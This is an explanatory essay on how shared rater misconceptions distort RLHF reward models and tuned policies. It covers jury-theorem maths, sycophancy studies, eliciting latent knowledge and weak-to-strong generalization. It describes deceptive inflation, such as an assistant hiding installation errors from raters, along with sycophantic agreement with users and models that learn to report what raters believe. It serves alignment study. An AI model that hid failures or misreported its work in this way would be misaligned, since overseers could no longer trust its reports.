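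The hardest number to estimate is s, the share of false claims that raters unanimously endorse. A developer could collect claims already known to be false and count how often all the raters endorse them. Multiplying the raters' individual error rates gives far too low an estimate because their errors are correlated. In a simulation in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), 14 advisers were each right 70% of the time. If they erred independently, they would all be wrong about five times in 100 million. With a correlation of 0.2 between their underlying judgements, they were all wrong about once in 2,000 items, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 67. Real panels can be worse. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items.

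The estimate also has to match the type of claim being rated. Raters may agree on a falsehood only once in 100 questions overall, but much more often on things they learned from a picture at school. A developer who used the overall figure for the tongue map would let the raters overrule a model that correctly rejected the map.

The developer should set the prior with the same care. If a model is right only 80% of the time when it is 95% confident, the prior odds should be 4:1, not 19:1. And if the model agrees with the raters, its agreement may add little evidence, because it may have learned the claim from the same textbooks they did.

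The factor 1/s is a maximum, and unanimity is often much weaker evidence than that. Suppose there is a 1% chance, whether F is true or false, that a common influence makes every rater choose F. Otherwise, each rater is independently right 90% of the time. Ten unanimous votes then favour F by about 36 to 1, but a hundred favour it by only 1.003 to 1, which is almost no evidence. A hundred independent raters who are each right 90% of the time would almost never all agree, so their unanimity is a sign that the common influence produced it.

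*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in police line-ups. It assumes that witnesses pick out a guilty suspect about half the time, the suspect is equally likely beforehand to be guilty or innocent, and 1% of line-ups are so biased that nearly everyone picks the suspect. Under these assumptions, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain, and beyond a certain point each further witness who agrees lowers the probability of guilt. The paper notes that ancient Jewish law acquitted a defendant whom the judges condemned unanimously.

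The effect depends on how often independent raters make slips. If they almost never did, 100 unanimous votes would be unsurprising and would be worth close to the full 1/s. The retests described earlier measure this rate, so they help a developer interpret agreement.

### Tracking correctness and bias together

Yang and colleagues built a similar calculation into JABER, a quality-control system that checks one label at a time. Given a label such as "F is the better answer", the system chooses whether to accept it, ask another reviewer to inspect it, obtain a new label, send the question to an arbitrator, or leave the question unresolved. The calculation assigns a penalty to each step and a larger one to a wrong final label.

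Many systems keep a single number for each label, the probability that it is correct. JABER keeps a probability for every combination of two facts: whether the label is correct, and whether a shared bias is affecting the reviewers. In its model, the probability that a reviewer supports the label is σ(w + d) if the label is correct and σ(−w + d) if it is wrong. Here σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula, w is the reviewers' reliability, and d is the push from the bias (0 if there is none). With w = ln 9 and a bias of d = 2 ln 9, reviewers support F at these rates:

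| | No shared bias | Shared bias towards F |
|---|---|---|
| F is correct | 90% | 99.9% |
| F is wrong | 10% | 90% |

If F is wrong and the bias is active, about 90% of reviewers will still support F. A system that treats their answers as independent evidence will assign F a higher and higher probability, as Yang and colleagues prove for any bias with d greater than w. JABER can rule out the 10% and 99.9% cells after enough reviews. But the ratio between the probabilities of the two 90% cells stays the same however many inspections it obtains, so it can't tell which of them is correct.

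The probability that F is correct therefore levels off short of certainty. If s is the initial probability of shared bias, the odds of F level off at their starting value times (1 − s)/s. With starting odds of 19:1 against F and s = 0.1, they level off at about 2.1:1 against, close to the 1.9:1 above.

Even a near match between the two cells can cause trouble. If a biased pool supported F 88% of the time and a reliable pool 90%, enough reviews would distinguish them. But the information in each review falls with the square of the gap, and the developer would have to know both percentages beforehand. Yang and colleagues' proofs assume that such parameters are known.

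A new label can help where another inspection can't if the bias affects the two differently relative to their reliability. A new rater who learned the tongue map at a similar school probably doesn't meet that condition.

Yang and colleagues tested the system on 40 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset based on Wikipedia. Eight of the starting labels were wrong. The reviewers were AI models, not people. To create correlated errors, the researchers gave the inspecting and relabelling models the same background account of each claim, which could be misleading. The arbitrator did not see this account and looked up evidence separately.

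JABER made no errors, but neither did four of the methods it was compared with. Its advantage was that it cost 2.7% less than a version that tracked correctness and bias separately, and 17% less than one that planned only one step ahead. One of the four, which fixed the order of its checks in advance, cost exactly the same as JABER. A method that treated reviews as independent cost less but made one error. With only 40 claims, the experiment can't show much about accuracy.

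One claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on 21 September 1937. It was published that day, so the starting label correctly marked the claim as refuted. The background account gave the date as 22 September, and both the inspecting model and the relabelling model followed it. JABER switched to the wrong label and estimated a 76% chance that it was right, but still sent the question to the arbitrator, who restored the correct label. JABER's calculation showed that more checking was worthwhile, but the correction came from an arbitrator who hadn't read the misleading account.

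### Asking raters to predict one another

Developers can also get more out of the raters by asking them a second question: what percentage of other raters will choose each answer?

**Bayesian truth serum** is a payment scheme that Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, explains how it works. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. Part of the payment rewards accurate predictions. The rest is the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's actual share divided by the geometric mean of its predicted shares. If F receives 90% of the votes and the geometric mean of the predictions was 95%, each vote for F earns ln(0.90/0.95), or about −0.05. If T receives 10% and the mean was 5%, each vote for T earns ln 2, or about 0.69.

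Under truth serum's assumptions, people can expect to earn most by giving the answer they believe, as long as others do the same. Paying them simply for agreeing with one another means they can do best by all giving the same uninformative answer. Truth serum would therefore help with raters who know the physiology but choose F because they think the requester wants it, but not with raters who believe the map, because F is their honest answer.

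*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) adapts the method to training language models. It repeats Prelec's warnings that the advantage of honesty shrinks when people already know how popular each answer is, and when they give the same answer for different reasons. Raters who all know that everyone was taught the map would meet the first condition.

**The surprisingly popular rule.** The same two questions can also help choose an answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes selecting the answer that is more popular than people predict. McCoy and Prelec's two-state example shows why this can work. People who saw the common evidence should predict that about 75% of votes will go to A, and people who didn't see it should predict 74%. The average prediction is about 75% in either state, because nobody knows which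 state is real. If A is true, it gets 80% of the votes, more than predicted. If B is true, A gets only 70%, less than predicted, so the rule correctly picks B.

On the tongue question, suppose the 90 believers predict that 96% of raters will choose F. The ten informed raters know how widespread the myth is and predict 86%. The average prediction is 95% for F, which leaves 5% for T. T actually gets 10%, so it is more popular than predicted and the rule picks it, even though most raters chose F.

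MIT News reported that the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote in tests on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices.

The rule depends heavily on the predictions. If the believers had guessed that 85% of raters would choose F, the average prediction would have been about 85%, and F would have won because more raters chose it than predicted. The rule can also overturn a correct majority. Suppose all the raters know the correct answer and predict that 99% will choose it, but 3% click the wrong button. The wrong answer then gets 3% against a prediction of 1%, and the rule selects it. McCoy and Prelec say the original proof applies to infinitely many respondents who reason perfectly and without noise, and they offer a statistical model that allows for noise. A developer using the simple rule would do well to retest the dissenters first.

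If all 100 raters choose F, the rule can't select T, because an answer with no votes can't be more popular than predicted. If the raters all predict that everyone will choose F, F is exactly as popular as predicted, and the rule can't choose between T and F. If they predict that 97% will, F is more popular than predicted and the rule selects it.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

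Bridging algorithms look for answers that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes, the system on the social network X that lets users attach explanatory notes to posts. Other users rate the notes as helpful or unhelpful, and the algorithm fits those ratings with a formula of roughly this form:

rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's general helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

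The system infers viewpoints from past patterns of agreement. If only one side likes a note, viewpoint accounts for most of its good ratings. If both sides like it, viewpoint can't explain the ratings, so the estimate of the note's general helpfulness rises. The system shows notes when this estimate is high enough.

This is a sensible defence against errors confined to one political camp, but the tongue map isn't one of them. If 90% of raters on the left and 90% on the right learned it at school, a note asserting F will attract support from both sides and score well for general helpfulness. The algorithm would treat this broad agreement as evidence for F, even though both sides agree because they had the same biology lessons.

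The result could differ if the ten informed raters dissented together on many misconceptions. The algorithm might then treat them as a separate camp, find that neither F nor T appealed to both camps, and show neither, which would avoid publishing the error. But this depends on the ten dissenters. If all 100 raters preferred F, there would be no disagreement to bridge.

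## Training on the ratings: what the reward model and the policy learn

Developers rarely check how strong a set of votes is as evidence before they train on it. They fit a reward model to the votes, then train the policy to score well on that model. Two short formulas approximate how often the trained policy will assert the tongue map.

### What sets the reward gap

Call the reward gap g, and let y be the share of raters who chose F. The reward model's average loss on this comparison is

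loss = −y ln σ(g) − (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(g)).

The slope of this loss is σ(g) − y, so training settles where the predicted share of votes for F, σ(g), equals the actual share, y. With y = 0.9, g is ln 9, or about 2.2, the same gap as earlier. The formula doesn't depend on the number of votes, so 9 out of 10 produces the same best-fitting gap as 9,000 out of 10,000.

The gap doesn't show how opinion is divided either. Ninety firm believers and ten physiologists produce the same gap as 100 people who would each pick F nine times out of ten. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging may not remove a lasting shift in raters' preferences, even if the raters are independent.

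If all 100 raters choose F, the slope of the loss is σ(g) − 1, which is negative at every finite gap g. The loss therefore keeps falling as the gap grows, but more and more slowly. The slope is −0.1 at a gap of 2.2 and −0.001 at 6.9. The votes no longer determine the size of the gap, so it depends on other parts of the training process.

The gap depends partly on how long training runs. In the simplest set-up, once the gap is large, each doubling of the number of training steps adds only about 0.7 to it, so a developer who stops early gets a smaller gap. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme scores, also limits the gap. The table shows the best-fitting gap after adding a penalty of (c/2)g² to the loss.

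| Votes for F | c = 0.01 | c = 0.001 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 of 100 | 3.4 | 5.2 | No finite value |

The penalty barely matters in the 90-rater case, but in the unanimous case it determines the answer, even though it is a technical setting that has nothing to do with taste. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) treats runaway certainty as a common failure of Bradley–Terry reward models and proposes a training objective that always has a finite optimum. A finite optimum limits the damage from a unanimous falsehood, but it also limits what the model can learn when raters are unanimous and right.

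The reward model's earlier training also matters. Developers usually build the reward model from a language model, so it may already represent the map as false, and the same weights score every other answer in the dataset. If raters preferred accurate answers on most other subjects, the reward model may have learned to use accuracy as a cue. Scoring F above T would then worsen its predictions on those subjects, so the gap may be smaller than the votes on this question alone would produce.

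### From the gap to the policy's answers

Recall that the policy maximises average reward minus (1/β) times its KL divergence from the base model. At the best policy, shifting a little probability from T to F can't improve the total. The shift gains g in reward, and it costs

(1/β) × ln(new odds of F / base odds of F)

in extra divergence, where the odds compare F with T. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

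new odds of F = base odds of F × exp(β × g).

This assumes that all answers asserting F share one score and all answers asserting T share another. With g = ln 9, the multiplier is 9 to the power β. The table shows how often the tuned policy asserts F, given how often the base model did.

| Base model asserts F | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 75% | 90% | 98.8% | over 99.9% |
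| 5% | 14% | 32% | 81% | 99.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 7.5% | 87% |

At β = 2, a model that asserted the map in one answer out of 20 before training asserts it in four out of five, while a model that asserted it in one out of 1,000 still answers correctly more than nine times out of ten. The policy starts to prefer F when β exceeds ln(base odds of T)/g, so the threshold rises in proportion to the base model's confidence in T, measured in log-odds. The threshold is 1.3 for the 5% model, 3.1 for the 0.1% model and 6.3 for a model that asserts the map once in a million answers. With a unanimous vote and a gap of 6.9, the thresholds fall to 0.4, 1 and 2.

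"Confidence" here means only that the base model's outputs rarely assert F. The formula depends on how often the model repeats the map, and a base model may repeat it often because many textbooks do, even if it has also learned the physiology.

If the base model gave F zero probability, no β could introduce it, because this kind of training only reweights responses the base model already supports (*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, 2026). In practice, language models give almost every string of words some tiny probability, so the only protection this offers against a common myth is that a very small starting rate takes a lot of optimisation to overcome.

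At β = 1, the formula looks like Bayes' rule, with 9:1 as the strength of the evidence. But it has no term for the chance that the raters are all wrong together, which should limit how far their votes can move the odds. Suppose a base model gives 19:1 odds against both the tongue map and the claim that Croatians pay in euros. Unanimous raters contradict it on both, and regularisation holds both reward gaps at 4.6. With β = 1, the policy will assert each claim 84% of the time. With the chances of shared error used earlier (10% for the map and 0.1% for the euro), the votes could justify a probability of at most 34% for the map but up to 98% for the euro. Halving β would bring both claims down to 34%. To treat them differently, a developer would need to know which one the raters were likely to get wrong.

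### When answers vary in quality

Real answers that assert F don't all earn the same score. Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result that allows for this. For any behaviour, such as asserting F, the change in its frequency after tuning is

covariance(behaviour, e^(β × reward)) / average of e^(β × reward),

where both quantities are calculated over the base model's answers. Training makes a behaviour more common if it tends to appear in the answers with the largest values of e^(β × reward), and less common if it tends to be absent from them.

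For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the covariance includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is how often the base model shows the behaviour. The factor is 0.25 when the base model asserts F half the time, 0.0475 at 5% and about 0.001 at 0.1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident base model effectively eliminates the amplification. That holds for weak optimisation but not in general, because the other factors grow with β. In the table above, the model that starts at 0.1% asserts F 87% of the time at β = 4.

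A few answers with unusually high scores can also reverse the direction of the change. Suppose every answer asserting F scores 1, while 99% of accurate answers score 0 and the other 1% are so well argued that they score 3. Answers asserting F then score 0.97 higher on average. If the base model is evenly split, the policy asserts F 70% of the time at β = 1 and 60% at β = 2, but only 20% at β = 3, because stronger optimisation increasingly favours the highest-scoring answers, which here are accurate. If the highest-scoring answers were instead eloquent defences of F, strong optimisation would make the policy assert F more often than the gap in average scores suggests.

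Even the sign of the reward gap doesn't follow directly from which kind of answer wins more votes. Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic for pairs in which one answer endorses a user's false belief and the other corrects it. The statistic is the average, over all such pairs, of the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsement. If the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, this average equals the reward gap.

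Averaging log-odds gives heavy weight to lopsided defeats. Suppose 70% of the answers asserting F beat accurate ones nine times out of ten, while the other 30% are garbled and win only once in 200. Answers asserting F then win 63% of all comparisons, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative (−0.05). In the running example, every pair splits 90 to 10, so the average is 2.2.

A real reward model won't fit the preferences exactly, but Shapira and colleagues also bound the effect of this error. If all the true and predicted win rates lie between 10% and 90%, a statistic of 2.2 guarantees a positive gap as long as the predictions are off by less than about 20 percentage points on average. An imprecise reward model will therefore usually still favour F.

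Best-of-N depends only on how the answers rank. If every answer asserting F outscores every accurate one, a gap of 0.01 has the same effect as a gap of 6.9. If a base model asserts F in one of every 1,000 answers on average, the chance that at least one draw asserts it is 0.8% with eight draws and 63% with 1,000.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

Shapira and colleagues apply this theory to sycophancy, which requires a mistaken user. Asserting the map in reply to a neutral question is therefore not sycophancy, but the covariance result still covers it because the result holds for any behaviour.

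The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken opinion to questions from general-knowledge tests, including TruthfulQA. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and says they think the answer is yes. In another variant, the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

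On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave higher average scores to responses that agreed with the user's error than to responses that corrected it. The result was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

These percentages may partly measure style. A model told to support the user may write more warmly or with fewer hedges, and the researchers didn't control for length or sentiment. The reward models are also small compared with many that companies use. Some prompts don't involve a fact, such as one that asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

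The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive gap and fell on those with a negative gap. Some agreement between the gap and these results was likely, since a reward model both measured the gap and picked the answers. Even so, the test shows that a gap measured on answers written to instructions carries over to answers another model gives without them. It doesn't show whether the gap came from raters who liked agreement, raters who shared the mistake, or something else.

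In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreement in the human data. They took three datasets of human choices and had a language model grade how agreeable each response was and whether the user's claim was valid. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website voted between two models. Community Alignment collected choices from people in five countries.

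| Dataset | Preferred response more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These win rates correspond to Bradley–Terry gaps of about 0.36 and 0.10. At β = 1, a gap of 0.36 multiplies the odds by 1.4, compared with 9 for the tongue map. The averages cover very different kinds of claim, so the pull could still be strong on particular questions. But they suggest that a belief held by nine raters in ten can distort an answer much more than a general liking for agreement does.

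Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right. On valid factual claims, the more agreeable response's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 14.5 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the margin varied by dataset, with +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement depends on the claims, the users and the instructions to annotators. However, a grading model determined which claims were valid, so any misconception it shared would have ended up in the valid group.

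Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that if raters reward answers that match their own beliefs, the effect should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the rater then shares all of the user's misconceptions. It should be weaker when someone else does the rating. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and the three datasets above differ in too many other ways to settle it. Even if the conjecture is right, using separate raters would help only with mistakes that the user makes and the rater doesn't. It wouldn't help, for example, if both had learned the tongue map at school.

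The paper also derives a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that endorses a user's false belief. When each type of answer has a single score, the penalty equals the reward gap. If a user says the tongue map is correct and the base model would agree 5% of the time, a penalty of 2.2 keeps the rate at 5%. Of all the policies that don't increase agreement, the one trained with this penalty is closest to the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

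To apply the penalty, a developer needs a way to detect agreement and a list of the prompts that contain false beliefs. Raters who believe the tongue map would leave the tongue question off that list. Penalising agreement on every prompt would penalise the model for agreeing with users who are right. The correction also has no effect on a neutral question, where the user states no belief to endorse, and it can't make the policy more accurate than the base model.

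### Raters who see only part of what happened

Raters can also misjudge an answer because they can't see everything the model did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this using the example of a software assistant that has to install two packages. The rater sees only a log of the output. If the second installation fails, the assistant can leave the error message in the log or use a command that hides it. In the paper's illustration, the rater scores the log of a failed installation at −4 if the error is visible and at +1 if it is hidden.

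In the general version, the rater sees some evidence, forms a belief about what probably happened and scores the behaviour by its expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF assumes the rater saw everything, so it trains the policy to maximise how good its behaviour looks to the rater. Collecting more data doesn't correct this.

Lang and colleagues show that this leads to two kinds of failure. In deceptive inflation, the policy looks better than the truly best policy because raters overestimate it more. In overjustification, the policy gets raters to underestimate it less, but does the task less well as a result. Scott Emmons, a co-author, gave Filan household examples in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house can sweep dirt under the couch, which is deceptive inflation. The child can also keep carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents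 notice the work, which is overjustification because it slows the cleaning and interrupts their television. A policy that looks best but isn't must do at least one of these if what raters observe depends only on what happened, with no randomness.

Raters can read all of an answer about the tongue but can't see the tongue's receptors, so we can treat the receptors as the hidden part. Suppose an accurate answer is worth 1 and an inaccurate one 0, and a rater is 95% sure that the map is right. To the rater, F then looks worth 0.95 and T 0.05, when their true values are 0 and 1. A policy trained to assert F makes raters overestimate its value and looks better as a result, which meets the definition of deceptive inflation. The model need not intend to deceive anyone, since the definition, as Emmons told Filan, deliberately leaves out what goes on inside the model and covers behaviour learned by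 trial and error.

A developer who knows that raters saw a clean log and assumed success can treat their approval as approval of success, not of hiding the error. But Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback and a perfect model of the raters' beliefs can leave some values undetermined. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. Suppose raters who see that log think the two cases are equally likely and give it a score of 3. The true values could be 3 for both cases, or 10 for hiding errors and −4 for not hiding them, because both pairs average 3. A developer who inferred the second pair would train the assistant to hide errors.

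The paper tests the remedy on four small simulated problems, using an artificial rater with exactly known beliefs. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, but the paper attributes one of those successes to luck, because the feedback hadn't fully determined the values there either.

When the feedback determines the values, small errors in the assumed beliefs provably cause only small errors in the result. But it would be a large error to assume that a rater is 95% sure the tongue map is wrong when they are 95% sure it is right.

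### When knowing the raters' beliefs is enough

People don't usually assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that raters judge behaviour by its features, such as whether a program contains a security flaw. A rater's score is then

sum over features of (strength the rater believes is present × value of the feature),

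and the true score is the same sum with the actual strengths. If the developer knows what the raters believed, their scores may reveal how much they value each feature. The developer can then recalculate the scores using the features that are really there.

In one of the paper's examples, raters review code. They value valid code and dislike security flaws, but they miss a flaw in one program and score it as if it had none. If they never notice a flaw in any program, their scores contain no information about how much they dislike flaws, and a reward function that favours flaws fits the feedback as well as one that penalises them.

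If a second program has the same relevant features as the first, but the raters notice its flaw and score it −7 instead of 3, the difference shows that they subtract 10 points for a flaw they notice. A developer who knows that the raters missed a flaw in the first program can then correct its score from 3 to −7. The raters don't have to spot every flaw, as long as they spot some and the developer knows which ones they missed.

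Lang and Forré call a model of the raters' beliefs complete when the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the true score. The model is complete if the actual features of every possible behaviour can be written as a weighted sum of the features that raters believed they saw in the examples. To meet this condition, raters must sometimes believe they have seen each bad feature that can occur.

Whether the tongue map meets this condition depends on how we define the feature. If we define the bad feature as "repeats the tongue-map myth", raters who believe the map will never report seeing it, because they think the map is true. We therefore can't tell from their scores how much they would mind the myth if they recognized it.

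If the feature is "states something false", raters will have seen it in answers on other subjects and marked it down, so the developer can learn how much they value accuracy. But to correct the scores for F and T, the developer would need to know that F is false and that the raters think it is true. The ratings can't provide this, because knowledgeable raters would vote the same way on a true claim. The method can recover what raters care about when somebody already knows where their beliefs are wrong, but that knowledge is usually missing when the raters share a false belief.

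Lang and Forré suggest that a developer might use two versions of a capable language model, one to represent what is really in an answer and the other to represent what a rater would think is in it. The second version could be the same model prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable stage of its training. The developer would learn values that predict the raters' scores from the second version's internal representations, then apply those values to the first version's.

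They call the imitation of raters' beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and they haven't tested it. For the tongue map, it would work only if the first version represented the map as false and the second as true. The correction would then come from what the model had learned from its training text, and the ratings would contribute only the fact that people prefer accurate answers.

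## From rated claims to new ones: learning the truth or learning what raters believe

Raters never see most of the questions that users ask, so the tuned model has to generalise from the claims they did rate. At least two rules would fit most of those ratings. The model could favour whatever it represents as true, or whatever raters would believe. These rules give the same answer about the boiling point of water but different answers about the tongue map.

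Suppose nobody asks the 100 raters about taste. A model that learned the first rule would answer T, if it represents T as true. A model that learned the second would answer F, because people like these raters believe the tongue map. It would then repeat a falsehood that no rating had rewarded, and a developer who searched the ratings for the cause would find none about taste.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

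*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known account of these two rules. It describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, where an AI system operates the machinery that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people judge the predicted video. Some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But to predict that video correctly, the system must have worked out, somewhere in its calculations, what would happen to the diamond.

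To get that information, the developers train an extra part of the model, called the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple cases where people can tell what happened, and hope it will also answer correctly in harder ones.

The reporter might become a direct translator, which restates the system's own conclusions in human terms. If the system tracks what occupies each point in space, for example, the translator checks whether the diamond is at any point inside the vault. Or the reporter might become a human simulator, which uses only the video and the list of actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. If a thief has left a convincing fake, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is still there.

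A direct translator can still be wrong, because it reports only what the model represents as true. If a base model learned the tongue map from the same textbooks as the raters, both rules lead to F.

Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that people label the simple cases perfectly. Even then, both reporters fit every label, so the labels can't determine which one training will produce. That depends on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to learn some rules rather than others that fit the data equally well. If people make mistakes, the labels favour the simulator, because it can reproduce those mistakes.

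The simulator may also be easy to build. Christiano and colleagues point out that a system that predicts the world already needs a good model of human behaviour, which the reporter could reuse. Similarly, a base model can learn what people commonly believe about the tongue before it sees any ratings.

All of this is a worst-case analysis. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they find one plausible case in which it would fail, so we can't infer from their argument how often real training produces a simulator.

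### A thousand rated claims

Suppose raters mark 1,000 claims true or false and get 30 wrong because of common misconceptions. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the base model represents all 1,000 correctly. The human simulator matches all 1,000 ratings and the direct translator matches 970. The comparison changes if the developer does something about the 30 errors:

| What the developer does with the 30 errors | Ratings the translator fits | Ratings the simulator fits |
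|---|---|---|
| Keeps them | 970 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 |
| Removes them | 970 of 970 | 970 of 970 |
| Corrects them | 1,000 of 1,000 | 970 of 1,000 |

Removing the wrong ratings only produces a tie, so inductive bias decides the outcome. Correcting them puts the translator ahead. Either way, the developer has to know which 30 ratings are wrong, and can't tell that from the ratings alone.

Someone also has to supply the corrected labels. Christiano and colleagues consider having the vault's operator write them, since the operator knows whether they tampered with the camera. The reporter could then learn to simulate a better-informed human. This would be good enough for the tongue map, because a simulated physiologist would answer T. Such a reporter would fail only on questions that physiologists also get wrong.

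We can put a number on the simulator's lead. Training usually penalises a model according to the logarithm of the probability it gave to each label. If the translator can't tell which claims the raters will get wrong, the best it can do is give each rating a 97% chance of matching the truth. Its total penalty is

1,000 × (−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 0.03 log₂ 0.03) ≈ 194 bits.

A perfect simulator has no penalty, so it leads by 194 bits.

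Whether that lead is decisive depends on how complicated the raters' errors are. In an idealised account of learning, minimum description length, the rule with the smallest sum of penalty and description length wins. Listing which 30 of the 1,000 claims the raters got wrong takes about 191 bits. If the errors had no pattern, the list would therefore cancel almost all of the simulator's lead, and it would be useless for new claims. If the errors do have a pattern, such as "believes the diagrams in school biology books", the description can be much shorter. Real training doesn't follow this account exactly, so the numbers indicate which factors matter but don't predict the outcome.

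With 10,000 claims and the same 3% error rate, the simulator's lead grows to about 1,940 bits, while the description of what raters believe hardly grows if the same pattern produces the errors. If the developer instead finds and removes 27 of the original 30 errors, the lead falls to about 29 bits, and a modest inductive bias towards the truth could outweigh it.

Christiano and colleagues expect some margin of this kind. If training on perfect data would produce the translator, training on data with a small enough number of errors should too. But the margin they have in mind is very small. A reporter that needs 10,000 examples can tolerate only an error rate well below one in 10,000, and a developer who wants a billion examples without a mistake needs a rate of about one in a billion.

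They think such rates may be achievable. Developers could penalise an answer only when people are confident it is wrong, train an AI critic to point out how those people might be mistaken, and recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter. Relying on confidence wouldn't help with the tongue map, because the raters are confident in it. A critic might help if it mentioned the taste buds all over the tongue and made some raters unsure enough to abstain.

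### Predictable errors and random ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, expects capable systems to learn the raters' errors. He thinks these errors are regular, predictable and quick to describe, so the rule that best predicts the ratings includes them, and a learner that is good enough at predicting ratings will find that rule. Christiano and colleagues cite another of his essays, in which a user labels examples by pressing a button and the best predictor of the labels must account for the user. They read the essay as tentatively optimistic about current systems and more worried about much more powerful ones.

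Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* includes a reply to this argument from Simplicia, who is hopeful about current methods and is debating Doomimir, who expects disaster. Simplicia finds the argument about systematic errors plausible as philosophy but can't reconcile it with experiments in which neural networks learn well from very noisy labels. Judging by those experiments, biased ratings might cause only a small loss of performance. Simplicia accepts that both results could be right for different kinds of system.

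In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. On average, a digit then had 11 correct labels out of 101, and 10 labels for each of the nine wrong answers. The best network still identified 91% of the digits in a clean test set, because the random labels roughly cancelled out and left a small surplus of correct ones to learn from. The networks needed more correctly labelled examples as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed about 2,000 when each came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50.

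Rolnick and colleagues also tried noise that favoured particular wrong digits, such as those that a network most easily confuses with the correct one. With 20 noisy labels for every correct one, accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was about as common as the correct label. The chance of each wrong label could depend only on which digit the image showed.

The tongue map meets neither condition. Ninety of the 100 raters choose F, so the wrong answer is the most common one. And a misconception affects particular claims, not a random selection of them. For a closer comparison, suppose annotators label every 7 that has a crossbar as a 1 and all other 7s correctly. If most 7s have no crossbar, "7" is still the most common label for a 7. But the crossbar is visible in the image, so the network can learn exactly when the annotators will be wrong.

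The noise experiments are evidence against any claim that networks learn whatever errors their labels contain, but not against Yudkowsky's narrower point, because the networks in those experiments had no way to predict which images had the wrong labels.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied errors that depend on the particular question. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a larger model on those labels. The small model (the supervisor) stands in for human raters, and the larger one (the student) for a model that knows more than its raters.

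They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct labels.

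Students nearly always did better than their supervisors. On 22 language datasets, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. But for ChatGPT reward models, students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' errors, since they agreed with the supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned more of the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, a student trained simply to fit the labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly. Yet larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, so a more capable student doesn't always fit the labels more closely.

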